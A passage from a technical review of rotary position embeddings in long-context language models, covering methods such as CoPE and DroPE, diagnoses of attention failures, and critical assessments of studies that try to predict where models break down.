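Llama 3 and Qwen3 lose nothing when a quarter of their pairs stop rotating, because those pairs hardly rotated before. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the same share includes pairs that make more than half a turn, and the models collapse. Phi-3 is the exception, possibly because it alternates between dense and sparse attention. The slowest pairs of most large-base models evidently contribute little position information at this length, but stopping a fixed share of pairs doesn't work for every model.

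*LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some slow pairs fail to learn their angles properly even though they complete a turn during training. If so, a method that adjusts only the pairs that don't complete a turn adjusts too few. This is consistent with the runs in which RoPE-ID improved greatly when its slowest pair made two turns instead of one. Li and colleagues describe the LongRoPE family as using perplexity to search for a separate scaling factor for each frequency, whereas YaRN uses a fixed formula.

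### Fading the slow pairs out

CoPE, short for Clipped RoPE, slows the slow pairs gradually instead of stopping some of them abruptly. It multiplies each speed below a starting speed by a weight that falls from one to zero:

$$w_j = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi u_j}{2}\right)$$

Here $u_j$ is the gap between the starting speed and the pair's speed, divided by the gap between the starting speed and the slowest pair's speed. It is 0 at the starting speed and 1 for the slowest pair, which stops completely. Li and colleagues raised the base of Llama 3 8B from 500,000 to 10 million and faded out pairs 44 to 63. With these settings, pair 45 keeps 88 per cent of its speed, pair 47 keeps 45 per cent and pair 55 keeps less than 1 per cent.

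Their argument for a gradual transition comes from signal processing. Cutting a band of frequencies sharply out of a signal leaves ripples that die away slowly, and in attention such ripples would raise the scores of arbitrary distant tokens. But a pair whose speed is set to zero still adds the same amount to the score at every distance, so the theorem about deleted frequencies doesn't directly describe either the abrupt or the gradual version.

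Li and colleagues trained a model of each kind on 64,000-token texts and used YaRN with a factor of 4 beyond that length. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a benchmark that combines retrieval with tasks such as summarisation and question answering. At 256,000 tokens, the averages cover only three of the five task types.

| Method | 8k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 55.7 | 55.7 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
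| Abrupt clipping | 54.8 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 18.2 |
| CoPE | 58.1 | 61.2 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 28.5 |

Much of CoPE's advantage comes from summarisation, where it scored 32.4 at 256,000 tokens, compared with 9.1 for ordinary RoPE. On HELMET's recall tests at that length, abrupt clipping did slightly better than CoPE, scoring 36.9 against 34.0, while RoPE scored 26.1. CoPE did best on RULER's needle-in-a-haystack test, with 78.5, compared with 60.5 for RoPE and 57.0 for abrupt clipping.

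These gains are weak evidence about unseen phases. CoPE already leads at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, lengths that occurred in training. At 256,000 tokens, YaRN's factor of 4 keeps the slow pairs within the angles seen in the 64,000-token training, with or without CoPE. Fading out all 29 pairs that had not completed a turn in Llama 3's original training also worked less well than fading out only 20. If unfinished turns were the whole problem, fading out all 29 should have worked at least as well.

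### Removing the encoding after training

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed RoPE completely. They argue that rescaling forces a trade-off. Slow pairs left at their original speed reach unseen phases in a longer text, but slowing them changes the scores of heads that match content, especially for distant tokens, whose angles are largest. In their tests, a model with YaRN but no further training behaved much like one that received only the last part of the text. Its perplexity stayed level, but it could not retrieve facts from further back.

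A model trained without a position code from the beginning avoids this dilemma but learns more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues explain the difference with a text made of one repeated token. Without a position code, every head spreads its attention evenly over such a text, and the gradients for the query and key matrices are zero. Token vectors are all nearly alike at the start of training, so ordinary text behaves in almost the same way, and patterns such as attending to the previous token emerge slowly. From the first training step, RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens.

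The DroPE method uses RoPE for most of training and then removes it. A short further phase of training, called recalibration, lets the model adapt, using texts no longer than those it was trained on before. The first experiment used models with about half a billion parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and removed RoPE at different points in training.

| When RoPE was removed | Validation perplexity |
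|---|---|
| Never | 21.72 |
| After 14,000 of 16,000 steps | 21.73 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| Before training | 23.77 |

The model whose RoPE was removed after 14,000 steps performed as well as the ordinary one at the training length. Gelberg and colleagues then tested retrieval at twice that length. They hid four facts in a text and asked for several of them by name, for one of them, or for all the values stored under one name. The table shows the success rate (%) over 500 trials.

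| Model | Several facts | One fact among several | Several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No code from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

They also applied DroPE to existing models. SmolLM-360M had been trained on 600 billion tokens with a context of 2,048. It regained 95 per cent of its performance on short tasks within 5 billion tokens of recalibration, and after the longest run, which used 120 billion tokens, its average score was slightly higher than before (53.4 against 53.1). The next table gives its success rate (%) at finding a single fact in longer texts.

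| Method | 2 times the training length | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

The margin was much smaller on real documents. Across all of LongBench, DroPE averaged 13.8 and YaRN 13.1. On three selected LongBench tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE after 20 billion tokens of recalibration, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 20.0 with neither.

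The comparisons with existing models favour DroPE somewhat, because recalibration gives it billions of tokens of extra training that the rescaled models don't get. Gelberg and colleagues also adjusted DroPE's attention temperature by minimising perplexity on held-out texts of the target length. The experiment with new models is fairer in the amount of training, since all of them trained on the same number of tokens.

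DroPE supports the periodic explanation in one respect. Neither version of its half-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 1,024 tokens, yet at 2,048 the version without rotations often succeeded while the RoPE version never did. The rotations at untrained distances must have been blocking information that the network could otherwise use. The RoPE version was also especially exposed to unseen phases, because 20 of its 32 pairs never complete a turn during training with a base of 1,000,000 and a length of 1,024.

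But DroPE removes the fast rotations along with the slow ones, so its success doesn't show whether unseen phases or accumulated noise caused the failure at longer lengths. The model trained without a code found several facts in only 9 per cent of trials, against 28 per cent for DroPE, although neither has rotations at test time. The two networks differ in what they learned during training. DroPE's single-fact accuracy also falls from 75 to 52 per cent between two and eight times the training length, even though no periodic code remains. Dilution may cause part of this decline despite the temperature correction, and so may the position signal that networks develop when they have no code.

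## Predicting failures from periodic structure

Anyone who knows a RoPE model's base and head dimension can calculate its periods before running it. A useful forecast of failure would also specify a length, a task or a kind of error before the test. Several 2026 studies attempt this, with mixed success.

### Current models and their decline within the context

In many recent models, a single RoPE base doesn't describe the whole network. Gemma 3 uses a base of 10,000 in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 1,000,000 in layers that attend to the whole text. Llama 4 mixes layers that use RoPE with layers that have no position code. Kimi Linear leaves position codes out of its full-attention layers and relies on recurrent layers for word order. DeepSeek-V3 rotates only 64 of the 192 coordinates in each query and key. When a slowly rotating pair of coordinates reaches an angle not seen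 in training, it affects only part of such a network, so a limit calculated from one base need not apply to the whole model.

Accuracy also falls well within the supported length. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (September 2026), Wu, Du and Peng tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on nine tasks from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts about people and objects in a long text. When the texts grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, average accuracy fell from 57 to 45 per cent in Qwen3 and from 55 to 48 per cent in Llama 3.1. The size of the drop is uncertain because each task had only 25 questions at each length. Unseen phases are an unlikely cause, since both models trained on texts longer than 16,000 tokens. Neither model's positional code repeats within that distance.

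### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Wu, Du and Peng trace such declines to two weaknesses in the scores of a single attention head. Take a query and two keys, and suppose that the first key scores higher at distance zero. For the query "country", for example, "France" should beat "chair". Let $D(m)$ be the first key's lead when both keys are $m$ tokens away. A semantic reversal occurs at every distance where the lead is negative, and the reversal rate for a text of $M$ tokens is the share of such distances:

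$$p_{\text{rev}}(M) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{m < M : D(m) < 0\}$$

The second weakness, positional insensitivity, occurs when moving a key by one token hardly changes its score $S$. If $|z_n|$ is the height of pair $n$'s wave, the relative change is

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1) - S(m)|}{U}, \qquad U = \sqrt{\sum_n |z_n|^2}$$

A head is insensitive at distance $m$ if $g(m)$ is below a chosen threshold $\zeta$.

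Fast pairs make a head more sensitive to position, but over a long text they also add the noise that Du and colleagues described, which makes reversals more common. Wu, Du and Peng count a pair as fast if it turns through at least $\Gamma$ radians within the text. They measure the fast pairs' share of the total by $r$, which is the same square root as $U$ taken over the fast pairs only, divided by $U$. For a head with $h$ pairs, they prove that

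$$\max_m g(m) \le \frac{\Gamma\sqrt{h}}{M} + R\,r$$

where $R$ depends only on the speeds. The first term limits what the slow pairs can contribute, and it shrinks as the text grows. To keep $g$ at $\zeta$ somewhere in the text, the head therefore needs a fast share of at least

$$r \ge \frac{\zeta - \Gamma\sqrt{h}/M}{R}$$

This minimum rises with length, and a larger fast share raises the lower bound on the reversal rate. The resulting theorem applies to the lead $D$ itself and uses its change from one token to the next. Beyond some length $M_{\max}$, either the reversal rate exceeds a chosen tolerance or the lead never changes by $\zeta$ between neighbouring positions. The theorem assumes that the query and keys stay the same at every length and that the values of $D$ over the text approximately follow a bell curve.

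The constants in the proof put the limit far beyond any current context. For 64 pairs and a base of one million, $\Gamma$ is at least 129 radians, or about 21 turns. Unless $\zeta$ is above about 1.3, which would require almost all the weight to be in fast pairs, the guaranteed reversal rate stays at zero until even the slowest pair has turned that far. According to the published formulas, this takes about 100 million tokens. The theorem shows that the two requirements conflict, but it can't be used to predict a failure at 16,000 tokens.

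For practical use, Wu, Du and Peng chose a much smaller $\Gamma$ by comparing predicted with measured noise in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. For Qwen3 it is about 6.2 radians, almost one full turn. It therefore divides the pairs in nearly the same place as Liu and colleagues' critical dimension, although the reasoning is different. With this division, the size of the measured noise was within 1 per cent of the prediction at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

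A forecast needs the weights that the model learned as well as the periods. In the same measurements, pair 51 alone accounts for 92 per cent of the summed squared wave heights in the leads between keys in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, though nothing in the RoPE formula singles it out. This pair turns only 31 degrees in 32,768 tokens, so it supports a steady preference and adds little noise. If its wave starts at a peak, its contribution becomes negative after about 95,000 tokens.

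### Diagnosing 49 task settings

Wu, Du and Peng based a diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, on the two weaknesses. It reuses queries and keys that the model computed during an ordinary benchmark run, so the model need not be run again. From each example it takes up to four tokens of the question and 16 of the context. It keeps their vectors fixed and calculates the scores they would have at every distance up to the length of the input. The calculation covers the 5 per cent of heads whose fast share varies most between tasks.

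The Semantic Score is one minus the average estimated reversal rate, and the Positional Score is the average of $g(m)$. Because the two have different scales, the tool ranks the task settings by each score, with rank 1 for the best. From the semantic rank $r_S$ and the positional rank $r_P$ among 49 settings, it calculates

$$w_S = \frac12 + \frac{r_S - r_P}{2 \cdot 48}$$

A setting that ranks 40th for semantic stability and 10th for positional sensitivity gets 0.81, which means reversal is its greater relative weakness. A high value doesn't mean reversals are frequent in absolute terms.

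The 49 settings come from nine benchmarks and contain 2,211 examples. Reasoning tasks mostly appeared more vulnerable to reversal, while tasks that require retrieving an item by its key from among many others appeared more vulnerable to insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66, and Wu, Du and Peng conclude that the tool captures intrinsic properties of the tasks.

Text length accounts for some of that agreement. Fifteen tasks appear at exactly two lengths, and $w_S$ is higher at the longer length for all 15 in Qwen3 and for 13 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen3, $w_S$ for the object-location task rises from 0.38 at 8,000 tokens to 0.74 at 16,000.

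One task has requirements obvious enough to check the diagnosis against. The model must return the item immediately before or after a given item in a list, so insensitivity to position should be the main danger. Llama 3.1's ranking is consistent with this, but for Qwen3 the three versions of the task have the three highest values of $w_S$, which would make reversal the main danger.

### Rescaling the fast pairs

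Wu, Du and Peng also used the diagnosis to choose an intervention. In settings with high $w_S$, they weakened the fast pairs, either by multiplying the pairs' contribution to the score by 0 or 0.5 or by stopping their rotation. In the other settings, they strengthened the fast pairs by factors of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Where nothing helped, they tried again with twice as many heads and a different set of factors.

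Based on the best result for each setting, accuracy rose in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen3 and 32 for Llama 3.1. Qwen3's largest gain was 20 percentage points, from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25, on counting objects in a 16,000-token text. Llama's was 25 points, from 0 to 3 out of 12, on the shortest version of the before-or-after task.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the best factor on the same examples they used to measure the gain, so these gains are not forecasts. If three independent changes were each as likely to help as to hurt, the best of them would help seven times out of eight. The real changes are related and often have no effect, which makes a lucky gain less likely, but improvement in about 64 per cent of settings after two rounds is still weak evidence.

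A stricter measure is to choose one change in advance and apply it to every setting in its group. The table gives the resulting average change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the first-round results.

| Change to the fast pairs | Group | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation stopped | High $w_S$ | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Multiplied by 0 | High $w_S$ | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | High $w_S$ | −1.2 | +1.7 |
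| Multiplied by 1.5 | Low $w_S$ | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Multiplied by 2 | Low $w_S$ | −0.8 | −20.4 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | Low $w_S$ | −1.0 | −37.3 |

Only two of the twelve averages rose by more than a point, both for Llama. The diagnosis had recommended strengthening the fast pairs, but doubling them cut Llama's accuracy on an easy multi-key retrieval task from 83 to 5 per cent. Either extra noise from the fast pairs or attention scores larger than any in training could explain the collapse.

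On the before-or-after task, weakening the fast pairs lowered Qwen3's accuracy on 3,000-token lists from 50 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent. This drop contradicts the diagnosis, but it is expected if the task needs exact positions. Wu, Du and Peng tried each setting only in its recommended direction, so we can't tell from their results whether that direction works better than the opposite one.

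### A collapse at 43 per cent of the context

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou made a more specific prediction, placing Qwen2.5-7B's breaking point at 49 per cent of its 131,072-token context. They observed it at 43.2 per cent. They gave the model 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, half about short passages and half about long stories. Its average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 0.56 to 0.30 as texts grew from 40 to 50 per cent of the context.

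Their formula places the breaking point at a fraction $\alpha$ of the period $P$ of the slowest wave:

$$L_c = \alpha P, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.4 \text{ to } 0.5$$

Wang, Min and Zou say that this range for $\alpha$, 0.4 to 0.5, applies to Qwen models, but they don't derive it. It matches the 40 to 50 per cent of the context where they saw the model fail, which suggests that they took it from that result. But their figure of 49 per cent leaves out $\alpha$. It is the assumed period of 62,832 tokens divided by the context length, which is closer to 48 per cent. With $\alpha$ included, the prediction would be 25,000 to 31,000 tokens, or 19 to 24 per cent of the context.

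The assumed period also doesn't match the model's actual base of 1,000,000. With that base, the formula predicts a collapse at 2.5 to 3.1 million tokens, about 20 times the model's maximum context.

Other choices made agreement more likely. Four of the five methods for locating the breaking point were limited to lengths between 30 and 60 per cent of the context, and the fifth to lengths between 35 and 55 per cent. A point picked at random between 30 and 60 would miss 49 by 8 points on average, so a miss of about 6 is not impressive. Wang, Min and Zou attribute the remaining gap to attention dispersion or an information bottleneck, whichever sets in first. They inferred the limits for these two mechanisms from the gap rather than measuring them, so the theory could have fit any earlier collapse.

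The drop in F1 may well be real, but every text kept its natural length, so the longer texts were also different stories with different questions. Some of the drop could come from those differences.

### Slow pairs in retrieval heads

Researchers have been better at predicting which parts of a model a failure would involve than the input length at which it would occur. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied retrieval heads, the small minority of heads that copy a needed token from earlier in the text. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a passage from a book and asked the model for it. Switching off the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58 per cent.

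Bayram tested two predictions about RoPE, and both failed. The first was that models with a larger base would have fewer retrieval heads. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42, but Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, both with a base of 500,000, had 47 and 87, and Qwen2.5, with a base of 1,000,000, had 59. These models differ in much more than their base, so the comparison can't isolate the base's effect. The second prediction was that retrieval would depend on the coordinates with the largest query weights, but removing those coordinates did no harm.

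The effect of zeroing coordinates in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2 depended on the coordinates' rotation speed. Bayram set some of the 128 coordinates to zero, starting with the slowest, and compared the effect with that of zeroing randomly chosen coordinates. The table gives accuracy (%) on texts of 4,096 tokens.

| Coordinates removed per head | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5 | 100 |
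| 16 | 88.5 | 100 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 98 |
| 48 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 64 | 7.0 | 37.5 |

Removing the 16 fastest coordinates had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the 16 slowest coordinates from 30 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 31 per cent. It also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent in OLMo-2, so the slow coordinates in Qwen evidently affect more than retrieval.

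The effect had the same direction in all five models tested, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. When Bayram altered 31 per cent of Mistral's retrieval heads, there was almost no effect, but altering all of them lowered accuracy by 69 points, so the first result did not mean that the slow coordinates were unimportant. Several of these runs used only one random seed. Chiang and Yogatama had already found the same dependence in three models, so the Gemma and Mistral results test a known effect on new models.

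The 16 slowest pairs in OLMo-2, which make up the 32 coordinates in the table, turn by at most about 12 degrees in 4,096 tokens. At that length they work almost like unrotated coordinates, and removing them mainly destroys information about content, which fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that slow pairs mostly carry content. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rotation causes retrieval to fail. It does suggest which heads would suffer if a longer text turned those pairs much further, but the length at which retrieval would fail remains unknown.

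### Forecasts made before the test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations of a model's internal workings should yield predictions that help people anticipate failures. When two explanations fit all the familiar data equally well, the only way to choose between them is to test where their predictions for new data differ.

By that standard, the length limits that Liu and colleagues computed from the base are among the better forecasts from periodic structure, because their formula uses only the old and new bases, the head dimension and the original training length. The formula for modulo-1,000 errors also gives exact predictions, but it follows from the digits the models ignored rather than from any wave. Kadlčík and colleagues' embedding repairs support a link between imprecise embeddings and wrong sums, but they do not predict a limit on number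 size.

Research outside periodic codes offers a clearer example of a forecast. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data: a string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or its brackets must nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one and still score almost perfectly. The rules classify "())(" differently, because its counts are equal but its brackets don't nest.

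Li and colleagues used only familiar kinds of strings to look for attention heads that marked where nesting breaks down. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new kinds of strings. But switching these heads off showed that some types of head had been suppressing the rule, so an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Some one-layer models also classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

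In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether individual answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, Llama 3 8B had to judge whether an item's price lay between two bounds. They first located the internal components that carry the comparison with those bounds. For each new question, they copied these components into the model's processing of questions it had answered correctly and checked whether the output changed as it should.

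The copying method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests with altered inputs. The score is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary price questions, a probe trained on the model's last internal vector scored 0.955, against 0.907 for the copying method. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.627 and the copying method only to 0.856. However, the copying method requires running the model on each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't be used to predict the length or number size at which a model will start to fail.
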